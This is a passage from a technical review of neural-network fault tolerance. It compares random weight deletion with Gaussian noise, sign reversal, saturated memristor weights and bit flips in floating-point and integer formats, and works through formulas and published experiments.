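Residual connections, which most large networks use, cause a similar mismatch. A residual connection adds a block's input, x, to the output its weights compute, F(x), so the next block receives x + F(x). If x is 10 and F(x) is −9, the total is 1. Shrinking F(x) by a tenth almost doubles the total, to 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. A later normalisation layer can't undo this because it rescales the total, not x and F(x) separately.

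Scatter can also cause a systematic error. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum after deletion averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.47. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average output is about 0.19 rather than zero. The formula for the mean is therefore exact for a single weighted sum but not once a nonlinear function has been applied.

### From one neuron to a whole network

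Calculating the exact effect of random failures on a whole network means averaging over every possible mask, and n neurons that can each fail or survive have 2ⁿ masks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that even approximating the average error to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for all networks. They obtained a usable estimate by restricting the problem. Their theorem is about neurons that fail and output zero, and it assumes that

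- each neuron fails independently, with a probability of at most about 0.0001 to 0.001
- every layer has at least about 100 neurons
- the network is smooth, and neighbouring neurons in a layer compute similar functions.

The last condition lets them treat a very wide network as a continuous one, with integrals in place of sums. Let dᵢ be the change in the output per unit of failure of neuron i, calculated as if a neuron could fail by a small fraction. The output error then has

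mean ≈ pΣdᵢ and variance ≈ pΣdᵢ².

The corrections to these estimates are of order (p + 1/n)² for the mean and (p + 1/n)³ for the variance. In a layer of n similar neurons, each dᵢ is proportional to 1/n, so widening the layer reduces the variance of the error in proportion to 1/n but leaves the mean error unchanged, as in the example of averaging n inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the error exceeds a tolerance ε is at most the variance divided by (ε − mean)².

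Calculating the estimate takes about as long as running the network once. In a test on small networks trained with different amounts of dropout, the variance estimate put 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 40.8% for the mean estimate. The failure rate in that test was 5%, well above the range the theorem covers, so the variance estimate may be useful for ranking networks even where the guarantee doesn't hold.

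The assumptions exclude most deletion tests. The approximation fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and deletion rates of 10% or 40% are hundreds of times too high for it. It also fails if the output depends on a single neuron. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of an output (x − α)², where x is that neuron's value. At x = α the slope is zero, so the estimated error is zero, yet setting x to zero changes the output from 0 to α².

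### The expected rise in the loss

Testers usually want to know how much worse the network's answers get. The loss L, the error score that training reduces, is a convenient measure because it changes smoothly where accuracy jumps. A small change δ in the weights changes the loss by approximately g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where the gradient g gives the slope of L for each weight and the curvature matrix H gives the rate at which those slopes change.

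Under random deletion, δᵢ is −wᵢ with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is −pwᵢ and its variance is p(1 − p)wᵢ². Averaging over masks gives

expected change in L ≈ −p g·w + ½[p² wᵀHw + p(1 − p) ΣHᵢᵢwᵢ²].

The terms in g·w and wᵀHw are the effect of shrinking every weight by a fraction p. The last term is scatter, and it uses only the diagonal of H because independent errors in different weights cancel on average. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, which removes the first term. (If training also penalised large weights, a small slope remains, and shrinking the weights raises the loss slightly.)

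The neuron with 1,000 inputs provides a check on the formula. Let the loss be ½(s′ − 10)², which is zero for the intact neuron. Then g = 0, wᵀHw = s² = 100 and ΣHᵢᵢwᵢ² = 2.5. At p = 0.1, the formula gives ½(0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 2.5) = 0.6125, which is half the expected squared error of 1.225 found earlier. The match is exact because this loss is quadratic in the weights.

Real networks are not quadratic, and the second-order approximation gets worse as p or the depth increases. Consider a chain of ten layers with one weight each and no nonlinear functions. The output is nonzero only if all ten weights remain, so its average is (1 − p)¹⁰ times the original output. The second-order approximation of this factor is 1 − 10p + 45p². At p = 0.01, both give 0.90. At p = 0.1, the true value is 0.35 and the approximation gives 0.45. At p = 0.4, the true value is 0.006, but the approximation predicts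 that the output grows to 4.2 times its original size.

ReLU adds another error, because the curvature at the intact weights contains no information about neurons that will switch off. For the neuron with a bias of −9.5, an extrapolation from the intact weights predicts an average output of −0.5, which ReLU can't produce. The formula also gives only an average over masks, so it can't predict the wide spread that Dangarikar and Merkel found.

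*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how reliable this kind of approximation is in language models. The experiment applied DARE to six released models, deleting parts of the changes made by fine-tuning and leaving the base weights alone. Dividing the surviving changes by 1 − p removes the shrinkage terms, leaving ½ × p/(1 − p) × ΣHᵢᵢΔᵢ², where Δᵢ is the fine-tuning change in weight i and H describes how sharply the model's next-word predictions change. The paper expresses the damage as a fraction of the effect of fine-tuning.

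In one model with a billion parameters, deleting 50%, 90% and 99% of the changes caused damage of 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%, close to the predicted 0.2%, 1.9% and 21%. Across all six models, the formula was accurate to within about a factor of two when the predicted damage was below 0.5, but it no longer worked above about 1.

In that model, fine-tuning had changed the weights by less than a thousandth of their total length, so these deletion rates are less extreme than they sound. Fine-tuning had moved another model's weights by 12% of their length, and deleting half of that change did 2.1 times the predicted damage. By the √p rule, deleting 1.4% of all a network's weights also moves them by 12%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of deletion move the weights in different directions, but it suggests that the formula may already be inaccurate at deletion rates of one or two per cent.

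### Training with random masks

Random masks like those in a deletion test are also used in training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, switched off random neurons, along with their connections, to keep neurons from depending too closely on one another. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, instead set random weights to zero, which is the same operation as random weight deletion. Both methods aim to improve the network's performance on new examples. They draw new masks throughout training, while the weights are still being adjusted, and the finished network normally runs with all its weights.

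If a neuron fails, every neuron in the next layer loses the same input, so their errors are related and may add up. Deleting random weights removes a different set of inputs from each neuron, so the errors are more likely to cancel. This may partly explain why Cheney and colleagues found that losing whole neurons did more harm than losing individual weights.

Training with random masks reduces the average loss over damaged networks. To second order, and with the usual rescaling, the masks add a penalty of ½ × p/(1 − p) × ΣHᵢᵢwᵢ² to the ordinary loss. This penalty is the scatter term, so training favours solutions in which no single weight matters too much. Sager and colleagues found that dropout spread the computation over more neurons, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that networks tolerated failures better when the dropout rate in training was close to the failure rate in use.

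Training with dropout may not protect a network against every kind of deletion test. Dropout normally compensates for the missing neurons, so training exposes the network to random variation in its signals but not to a drop in their average size. A deletion test without rescaling causes both. The amount of damage also varies little during training, so a network trained at a fixed dropout rate of 10% almost never encounters damage near 40%. *Dropout as data augmentation* (2015) points out that the fraction of neurons dropped is nearly always close to the chosen rate, and proposes drawing the rate itself at random to vary the damage more.

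*A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (Wu, Wang and Grama, 2024) gives an upper limit on sample complexity under random faults that is the same as the standard limit for learning without faults. Sample complexity here is the number of training examples needed to find, with high probability, a network that performs nearly as well under faults as the best one of its kind. The limits match because the predictions of a randomly damaged network, averaged over masks, are an average of the predictions of ordinary networks with the same layout, and averaging doesn't make a family of networks harder to learn.

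If an adversary chooses the worst fault for each example, the number of examples needed for learning can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of possible faults. A network with a million weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible deletion patterns. Wu and colleagues proved a far smaller bound for weight deletion in threshold networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1. For L layers of N neurons and d inputs, the number of examples grows at most roughly as dLN³ + L²N⁴ + d²N². This is still large for a real network, but it grows polynomially with the network's size instead of exponentially.

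The proof uses the fact that deleting a weight has the same effect on a neuron's sum as setting the matching input to zero. A neuron with d inputs has up to 2ᵈ damaged versions, and their outputs on any input match the intact neuron's outputs on up to 2ᵈ copies of that input with different entries set to zero. With n examples, that makes at most n2ᵈ inputs, and a standard result limits the number of ways a threshold neuron can label them to about (n2ᵈ)ᵈ. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows only as d² when n is fixed.

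Wu and colleagues leave the case of ReLU networks open, and their theorems don't provide a fast way to find the most tolerant network. They also compare the learned network only with the best one of its kind, which may itself fail badly when weights are deleted.

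## Deletion compared with noise, sign reversal and saturated weights

A faulty weight can become zero, as in deletion, but it can also drift slightly, change sign or stick at the largest value the hardware can hold. The damage depends heavily on which of these happens. A network that still works fairly well after deletion may fail completely when a small share of its weights saturate.

### Matching corruptions by squared change

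Deletion, sign reversal and Gaussian noise can be compared by the expected squared change in the weights, the average of Σ(w′ − w)² over many trials, where w is a weight's original value and w′ is its corrupted value. The share of affected weights is an unsuitable measure because Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, while deletion sets a few to zero. Deleting each weight with probability p gives an expected squared change of pΣw². Reversing a weight's sign moves it by 2w, twice as far as deleting it, so reversing each weight with probability r gives 4rΣw². Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of n weights gives nσ².

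The neuron from the previous section has 1,000 inputs of 1, with 600 weights of +0.05 and 400 of −0.05, and an intact sum of 10. Deleting each weight with probability 0.1 produces an expected squared change of 0.25, added up over the individual weights. Gaussian noise produces the same total with a standard deviation of 0.0158, about a third of the size of each weight, and sign reversal does so at a rate of 2.5%. For weights that stick at +0.5, ten times the normal size, the matching rate is about 0.1%.

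| Corruption | Weights changed, on average | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation | Expected squared error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, p = 0.1 | 100 | 9.0 | 0.47 | 1.225 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.0158 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Sign reversal, r = 0.025 | 25 | 9.5 | 0.49 | 0.494 |
| Stuck at +0.5, 0.1% of weights | 1 | 10.5 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

The standard deviations are almost equal, so for this neuron the expected squared change is a good guide to scatter, though a poor one to the mean. Noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it, so the mean stays at 10. Deletion sets weights to zero, which shrinks the mean. Reversal changes each affected weight by twice as much but, at the matching rate, affects a quarter as many weights, so it shrinks the mean half as much.

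Deletion has the largest error in the table, almost five times that of noise, but most of that error is shrinkage, which many networks tolerate. If the tester divides the surviving weights by 0.9, the expected squared error falls to 0.278, close to the figure for noise. At low rates, noise is therefore a reasonable substitute for deletion if the network tolerates shrinkage, but too mild if it doesn't.

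Every weight in this neuron has the same size, so constant noise and noise proportional to the weight have the same effect. The choice matters in a real layer, where weights differ in size, because only proportional noise, with a standard deviation of √p times the size of each weight, matches deletion weight by weight. Constant noise also makes zero weights nonzero, so it can restore connections that pruning removed.

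### One per cent of weights, with different wrong values

Real faults don't occur at matched rates. If 1% of the weights are faulty, the damage depends on the values they take. Deleting 1% of the neuron's weights moves the average sum from 10 to 9.9, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Reversing 1% moves it to 9.8, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Sticking 1% at +0.5 raises it to 14.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the expected squared error is about 760 times that of deletion.

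Deletion can't change a weight by more than the weight's own size, so deleting a small weight has a small effect. Reversing a weight's sign changes it by twice its size. The change from saturation depends on the hardware's range, so a weight of 0.001 that sticks at 0.5 may become one of the largest in the layer. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but only about one weight in 16,000 changes by more than four times the noise's standard deviation.

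Saturation also does more harm when all the stuck values have the same sign. If half of the faulty weights were stuck at −0.5 instead, the average sum would be 9.9, the same as for deletion, but the standard deviation would still be 1.6. Memristor designs commonly store a signed weight as the difference between two cells, so a cell stuck high can push the weight either up or down. *STAR* injects faults into both sets of cells and notes that earlier work on the same kind of self-repairing network concentrated on weights stuck at 0.

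Finally, a corruption that changes only a few weights can cause rare, large errors even when its average effect is modest. Suppose the stuck value were +5 instead of +0.5. The matching rate would then be one weight in 100,000, so about 99% of masks would leave the sum unchanged and about 1% would move it by 5. Noise applied to all the weights, with the same expected squared change, almost never moves the sum by more than 2. A test with 20 masks would miss the saturation fault about four times out of five.

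### Deletion and noise on AlexNet

In 2017, Cheney and colleagues compared connection deletion, neuron deletion and Gaussian noise on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three dense (fully connected) ones. They damaged one layer at a time and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000 possible labels. The intact network scored 0.791, and random guessing would score 0.005.

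Deleting half the connections into the first convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 0.269. The same damage reduced accuracy to 0.607 in the second layer, and accuracy stayed at or above 0.708 in each of the other three. In the first two dense layers, deleting 80% of the connections removed less than 5% of the network's accuracy. Deleting whole neurons was much more harmful than deleting connections in the first convolutional layer, where losing half the filters removed over 95% of the accuracy and losing half the connections removed 66%.

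Accuracy fell almost linearly as more weights were deleted from the first layer, whereas deletions in the upper convolutional layers had little effect at first and then reduced accuracy steeply. Cheney and colleagues suggest that several connections into an upper layer carry overlapping information, and that the first layer lacks this redundancy because its only inputs are pixels. Damage to an early layer also passes through more of the network, but they doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the third, fourth and fifth layers were about equally robust.

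The number of inputs to each neuron may also affect robustness. Each neuron in the first layer adds up 363 inputs, compared with 1,200 in the second, 1,728 to 2,304 in the next three, and 4,096 or 9,216 in the two robust dense layers. Scatter matters less when a sum has more terms, so the formulas predict roughly this order of robustness. But the layers also differ in other ways. For example, AlexNet was trained with dropout on those two dense layers, and Cheney and colleagues consider their robustness unsurprising for that reason.

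In the noise experiments, Cheney and colleagues changed every weight in a layer and scaled the noise to the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Noise of magnitude 1, equal to that standard deviation, reduced accuracy by less than 6% when applied to any layer above the second. This loss is surprisingly small. The average weight is close to zero, so noise of this size produces about the same expected squared change as deleting every weight in the layer, which would reduce the network to guessing.

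The signal-to-noise ratio explains most of the discrepancy. Noise with k times the typical size of a weight leaves the mean of a sum unchanged and gives it a standard deviation of about k√(Σwᵢ²xᵢ²), provided that large weights don't tend to go with large or small inputs. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is then the same as for deletion at

p = k²/(1 + k²).

When k is small, this is almost the same as matching by squared change, which gives p = k². At k = 1, though, it gives p = 0.5, while squared change gives p = 1. Cheney and colleagues' results fit 0.5 much better, since deleting half the connections in the top three convolutional layers lowered accuracy by up to 10.5%. Squared change is therefore a fair way to match corruptions only while most of the signal survives. In VGG-16, a deeper network, noise of magnitude 2 (equivalent to p = 0.8) in the later layers lowered accuracy by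 up to about 24%.

### Saturated weights in a memristor network

Cheney and colleagues didn't test saturated weights. Khan and Sabuj (2026) compared them with weights stuck at the minimum in *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*. They simulated a spiking neural network, in which neurons add up their input over time and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The first layer connects 784 pixels to 1,024 neurons through 802,816 simulated memristors, and a second layer, the readout, classifies the input from the neurons' pulses. First-layer weights run from 0 to 1, so a memristor stuck at its minimum has a weight of exactly 0, which is the same fault as deletion.

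The table gives accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, averaged over five networks. Without faults, the networks scored 95.15%.

| Faulty cells | Stuck at 0 after training | Stuck at maximum after training | Stuck at 0 during training | Stuck at maximum during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.77 | 10.41 | not tested | not tested |
| 10% | 65.09 | 9.85 | 94.84 | 89.93 |
| 20% | not tested | not tested | 94.01 | 89.26 |
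| 30% | 34.96 | 10.65 | 86.14 | 89.01 |

With 5% of the cells stuck at 0 after training, the network still got four digits out of five right, but with 5% stuck at the maximum, it did no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy fell from 85.92% to 72.92% with 5% stuck at 0, and to 14.27% with 5% stuck at the maximum.

The gap comes largely from how the network converts a cell's state into a weight. As the state goes from 0 to 1, the cell's resistance falls linearly from 420 ohms to 10 ohms. The weight depends on conductance, the inverse of resistance, so it rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A cell halfway through its range has a weight of only about 0.023, while a saturated cell has a weight of 1. If the halfway cell sticks at the maximum, its weight changes by 0.977, which is 42 times the change if it sticks at 0.

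The firing threshold is also 1, so one pulse through a saturated cell can make a neuron fire, whereas it would take about 43 simultaneous pulses through mid-range cells. With 5% of cells stuck, each neuron has about 39 saturated inputs, with a total weight of about 39. The other 745 inputs would have a total weight of 17 if they were all mid-range. The layer has no negative weights to offset the saturated ones. Each neuron then responds mainly to a random set of pixels, and the readout can't use these new responses because it was trained on the original ones.

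This is an extreme case, because the maximum weight is far above a mid-range one. A design with a narrower range should lose less to saturation. The deletions were also more harmful here than in AlexNet's upper layers, possibly because at most 24 of the 1,024 neurons can fire at each time step, so small changes in their totals can alter which ones fire.

Training with the faults present helped a great deal, which Khan and Sabuj consider consistent with partial adaptation. Two of their control experiments suggest that the first layer recovered little from saturation. A readout trained on a first layer with fixed random states reached 86.17%, and a readout trained directly on the pixel pulses, with no first layer, reached 92.65%. A first layer with saturated cells gave 89% to 90%, only slightly better than a random one and worse than none.

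With a 30% fault rate during training, cells stuck at 0 did more harm than saturated cells on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, saturated cells did more harm, with an accuracy of 79.01% compared with 80.32% for cells stuck at 0. So deletion is not always less harmful than saturation when a network can adapt to its faults during training.

Khan and Sabuj also gave every cell small random deviations in its electrical properties before training. With a standard deviation of 25%, MNIST accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Small errors spread over all the weights seem to do little harm in this network, although training could have compensated for these too.

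### Sparse networks and the importance of signs

In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) tested networks with three layers of 1,000 neurons and only 1% of the possible connections, or about eight to ten per neuron. After each pass through the training data, the training procedure removed the weakest connections and added new ones elsewhere.

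On four image datasets, deleting random connections from the finished networks reduced accuracy steadily from the start, reaching its minimum at about 80% deletion. Random deletion in AlexNet's first layer also reduced accuracy steadily. The formulas predict early damage in the sparse networks, because each deletion removes a noticeable part of a sum with only ten terms. The order of deletion mattered even more than the number of weights deleted. Deleting the largest weights first ruined the networks within the first few per cent of deletions, while deleting the smallest first did little harm up to about 80%.

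Sulyok and colleagues also added Gaussian noise and, separately, shuffled the weights. For the shuffling, they divided each layer's range of weights into bins of equal width and swapped values only within a bin, so wider bins allowed larger changes. Accuracy fell quickly under both treatments. Shuffling reduced it slightly more at the lowest settings, and noise reduced it more at higher ones.

This crossover may only reflect the choice of scales. At a setting of 0.1, the bins are a tenth as wide as the layer's range of weights, while the noise is a tenth as large as its average weight. If the values in a bin of width h are evenly spread, shuffling them produces the same expected squared change as noise with a standard deviation of h/√6, or 0.41h. The range of weights in a layer is usually many times the average weight, so at equal low settings shuffling probably changes the weights more.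 At higher settings, the change from shuffling is limited because no weight can leave the layer's existing range, while noise can keep growing.

The paper is also inconsistent about which training method protects better against noise. The results section reports a small advantage for placing new connections by a prediction rule, but the discussion attributes the advantage to placing them at random.

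Even a well-matched comparison can mislead, because squared change doesn't measure which properties of the weights a network relies on. Jankowski and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer to tell two kinds of image apart, then redistributed the sizes of the weights without changing their signs. Accuracy barely changed on the easy task of telling 0 from 7. When they also disturbed the arrangement of signs, accuracy fell to chance. Assuming normally distributed weights whose sizes can move freely within a layer, redistributing the sizes alone produces about the same expected squared change as deleting 73% of the weights or reversing the signs of 18%.

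Keeping every connection's sign does not always preserve accuracy, which dropped sharply on the hard task of telling 7 from 9. The effect of reversing signs also depends on which ones change. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that a few chosen sign reversals can ruin a network, while up to 100,000 random ones often do little damage.

### The case for graded noise

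Some researchers prefer noise to deletion even to imitate an injury. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that names pictures and compared its mistakes with those of 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They selected between 10% and 100% of the hidden units in one layer at a time and multiplied each associated weight by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ between 1.1 and 2.0.

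They argue that this noise preserves the statistical structure of the weights while lowering the signal-to-noise ratio, much as uniformly weakening connections does in a well-known theory of aphasia. The formulas support the point about signal-to-noise ratio but not the analogy, because zero-mean noise doesn't weaken connections on average, whereas deletion multiplies their average strength by 1 − p. A tester could imitate uniform weakening exactly by multiplying every weight by the same number between 0 and 1.

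The noise is also too strong to preserve much of the weights' structure. The expected squared change to each selected weight is σ²w², which is 1.2 to 4 times the squared change from deleting it. The noise reverses the sign of about 18% of the selected weights at σ = 1.1 and 31% at σ = 2.0.

They also argue that noise is graded, whereas dropout produces "discrete, non-monotonic effects" and zeroing activations tends to cause catastrophic failure. Random weight deletion is graded too. In a matrix with millions of weights, p can rise in tiny steps, and the mean and signal-to-noise ratio of a typical sum fall smoothly as p rises. Roll and colleagues used the deletion rate to measure severity. The argument is stronger against silencing whole units, which the earlier picture-naming study by Yang and colleagues compared with noise while developing the method.

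They also count the ability to damage one layer at a time in favour of noise, but deletion can be done one layer at a time too. Cheney and colleagues and Roll and colleagues both deleted weights this way.

One advantage of noise is that a tester can increase it more gradually than deletion. The tester can draw a single random pattern and scale it up from zero, so that every weight moves continuously away from its original value. The closest equivalent for deletion is a nested series of masks, in which each weight still disappears in one step. But the 2026 experiments began at σ = 1.1, so they did not test mild noise. When the noise covers every unit in a layer, σ = 1.1 gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as deleting 55% of the weights, and σ = 2.0 gives the same ratio as deleting 80%.

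The choice of method could affect the comparison with patients. The damage that best reproduced a patient's pattern of correct answers had, on average, a σ of about 1.5 and covered two thirds of the units. Noise of that strength reverses the sign of about a quarter of the selected weights, which losing connections would not do. Yang and colleagues accept that other methods of damage could produce different patterns, and say that repeating the study with those methods would strengthen its findings.

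## Deletion compared with bit flips

A bit flip can leave a weight almost unchanged, bring it close to zero or make it enormous. The outcome depends on the number format and which bit is flipped, so deletion is a fair substitute for bit flips in some formats and far too mild in others.

### Flipping the bits of 0.05

Floating-point formats divide a number's bits into three groups. One sign bit says whether the number is negative, the exponent bits set its scale, and the fraction bits set its exact value at that scale. The number is

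w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + f)

where s is the sign bit, e is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out, f is a fraction from 0 up to 1, and the bias is a constant that makes room for small scales. Float16 has five exponent bits, ten fraction bits and a bias of 15. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, has eight exponent bits, seven fraction bits and a bias of 127.

The weight 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. In float16, its stored exponent is −5 + 15 = 10, which is 01010 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11010, or 26. This multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. In bfloat16, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ and gives about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

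| Bit flipped in 0.05 | Result in float16 | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Exponent, top bit | 3,277 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent, 2nd bit | 0.0002 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent, 3rd bit | 0.8 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exponent, 4th bit | 0.0125 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exponent, 5th bit | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Exponent, 6th bit | none | 0.8 |
| Exponent, 7th bit | none | 0.0125 |
| Exponent, 8th bit | none | 0.1 |
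| Fraction, top bit | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Fraction, lowest bit | 0.05002 | 0.0498 |

Deletion changes this weight by 0.05. Four of the sixteen possible flips in bfloat16 have almost the same effect, because they leave a weight of 0.0002 or less. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *RangeGuard*. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight and, like deletion, can't change it by more than its original size, while flipping one from 0 to 1 at least doubles the weight.

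The pattern in the table is typical because trained weights are usually small. With an eight-bit exponent, every weight between about 0.00003 and 2 in size has a top exponent bit of 0, followed by three 1s. Flipping the top bit makes the weight enormous, and flipping any of the next three nearly deletes it. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found this bit pattern in three image classifiers with 32-bit weights, which also have eight exponent bits. When they flipped one random weight bit per image, over 99% of the resulting misclassifications came from the top exponent bit. That bit is only one of the 32 in each weight, but by their figures 57% to 77% of the flips that hit it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

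Flips in a number's lowest bits have almost no effect. *LM-Fix* (2025), which describes an error detector for language models, reports that the flips the detector missed were mostly in these bits and made no meaningful difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* proposes a memory that saves energy by leaving the five lowest bits of each bfloat16 number unprotected.

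### Bit flips in 8-bit integers

Many systems convert trained weights to 8-bit integers to save memory, a process called quantisation. Each weight becomes a whole number of steps, usually sized so that the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps from zero. In the standard signed format, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If a layer's largest weight is 0.127, one step is 0.001 and the weight 0.05 is 50 steps, or 00110010. Flipping its top bit gives −78 steps, or −0.078. Flipping its lowest bit gives 51 steps, or 0.051.

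No flip can move the weight by more than 128 steps. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the root-mean-square change is

√((1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128²)/8) = √(21,845/8) ≈ 52 steps.

Deleting a weight that is 50 quantization steps from zero changes it about as much as a typical random bit flip does. For a weight 5 steps from zero, the typical flip is ten times as large as the deletion. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the available range the weights use. One unusually large weight can stretch the range, which makes each step bigger and every flip in that layer more harmful.

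Integer flips also cause both shrinkage and scatter. Let q be the bit error rate, the probability that any given bit flips, and let v be the weight in steps. Adding up the effects of the eight bits gives

mean = (1 − 2q)v − q

variance = 21,845 q(1 − q).

This variance is the same for large and small weights, whereas the variance from deletion grows with the square of the weight. Integer flips therefore behave more like constant Gaussian noise than like deletion, and like that noise, they can restore pruned connections.

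A bit error rate is not a deletion rate. An 8-bit weight escapes damage only if all eight bits survive, so the share of weights with at least one wrong bit is

1 − (1 − q)⁸ ≈ 8q when q is small.

With 8-bit weights, a bit error rate of 0.1% damages 0.8% of the weights, and a rate of 1% damages 7.7%. With 16-bit weights, the share damaged is about 16 times the bit error rate. To imitate a bit error rate of 0.1% in 8-bit weights, a tester would therefore need to delete at least 0.8% of them, and more if most weights are well under 50 quantization steps from zero.

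Deletion isn't possible with one-bit weights, because the two stored values are normally +a and −a and no bit pattern means zero. A flip reverses a weight's sign but can't increase its magnitude, so flips are as mild as they can be. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) reports tests in which one such language model began to lose accuracy only when more than 5% of its weight bits were wrong. A version that used 8-bit instead of 4-bit numbers for the signals between neurons began to fail above 2%.

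### Early measurements on image classifiers

In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) were among the first to test bit flips on a large scale, using six networks that recognise images or speech. They acknowledged evidence that networks tolerate the removal of weights and neurons, but objected that removal is "not how faults typically manifest in hardware". They flipped random bits in fixed-point weights, whose values are whole-number multiples of a set step size. For one small network, they compared the simulation with a chip running at reduced voltage, and the classification errors differed by 12% on average.

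Every network kept its full accuracy up to some bit error rate and then got worse rapidly. When all six networks used the same 16-bit format, the highest rate that didn't reduce accuracy ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ in VGG16, a large image classifier, to 6 × 10⁻⁶ in a small digit classifier. Within a single network, the most tolerant layer could withstand a rate 2,781 times as high as the least tolerant layer could. Layer size probably accounts for part of that gap, since a layer with more weights receives more flips at the same rate.

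Error tolerance also depended on the number format. A second digit classifier tolerated ten times as many errors in an 8-bit format with a narrow range as in the shared 16-bit one. The intact network didn't need the wider range, which allowed errors in the highest bits to cause larger, more harmful changes in the stored values.

As in the deletion tests, results varied widely around the average. Reagen and colleagues tried 100 patterns of bit flips on one digit classifier at a rate of 0.1%. The mean classification error was 12.2% but the median was only 6.8%, because a few patterns caused much more error than the rest.

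Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, studied chips that save energy by running their memory at a voltage low enough to cause errors. In their model, every bit of every quantised weight flips with the same probability. They found that quantisation details that barely affected an intact network could determine whether a damaged one worked. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with a single range for all its 8-bit weights misclassified 86% of the images at a bit error rate of 0.05%. With a separate range for each layer, it misclassified 5.5%. Without bit errors, both versions misclassified between 4% and 5%.

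Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −0.65 decibels at a bit error rate of 1%, which damages 7.7% of 8-bit weights. At that ratio, the mean square of the errors is about 1.16 times that of the weights. Setting k² to 1.16 in the formula p = k²/(1 + k²), from the comparison with Gaussian noise, gives an equivalent deletion rate of about 54%. The conversion is rough, but a test that deleted only 7.7% of the weights would clearly be too easy.

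### One flip in a language model

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used a fault injector called LLMFI to flip bits in three language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, mostly in float16. Each trial had one flip, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result, and they ran ten trials for every question.

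Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 65.5% over the 13 tasks without faults, 63.97% with one flipped bit in one weight, and 61.92% with two flipped bits in the same weight. These average losses look small because most flips are harmless. If only the top exponent bit matters, one flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting it and two flips have a 2 in 16 chance, so the second flip should roughly double the loss. The loss did rise from about 1.6 points to 3.6. Under the same assumption, flipping the top exponent bit would lower the score by about 25 points, since the 1.6-point loss is an average over 16 bits.

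The tests of separate bit positions support this estimate, although they flipped bits in intermediate results instead of weights. On a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping the top exponent bit reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%. Flipping any other bit left it at 80.46% or higher.

Huang and colleagues found quantised integers the most tolerant format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's weakness relative to float16 to its larger exponent field. Float32 and bfloat16 both have eight exponent bits, but float32 has twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit its exponent. This advantage disappears when the formats are compared at equal bit error rates, because the top exponent bit of each weight is then equally likely to flip in both.

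A flipped weight does more harm than a flipped intermediate result when the answer is long, because the model reuses the wrong weight for every word. On one programming test, the three models averaged 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with a fault in an intermediate result and 38.23% with a fault in a weight. The study's raw losses were larger for mathematics and programming than for multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't show that those abilities are more fragile. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions still gets half right, which limits how far its score can fall. According to *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), correcting for guessing reverses the ranking.

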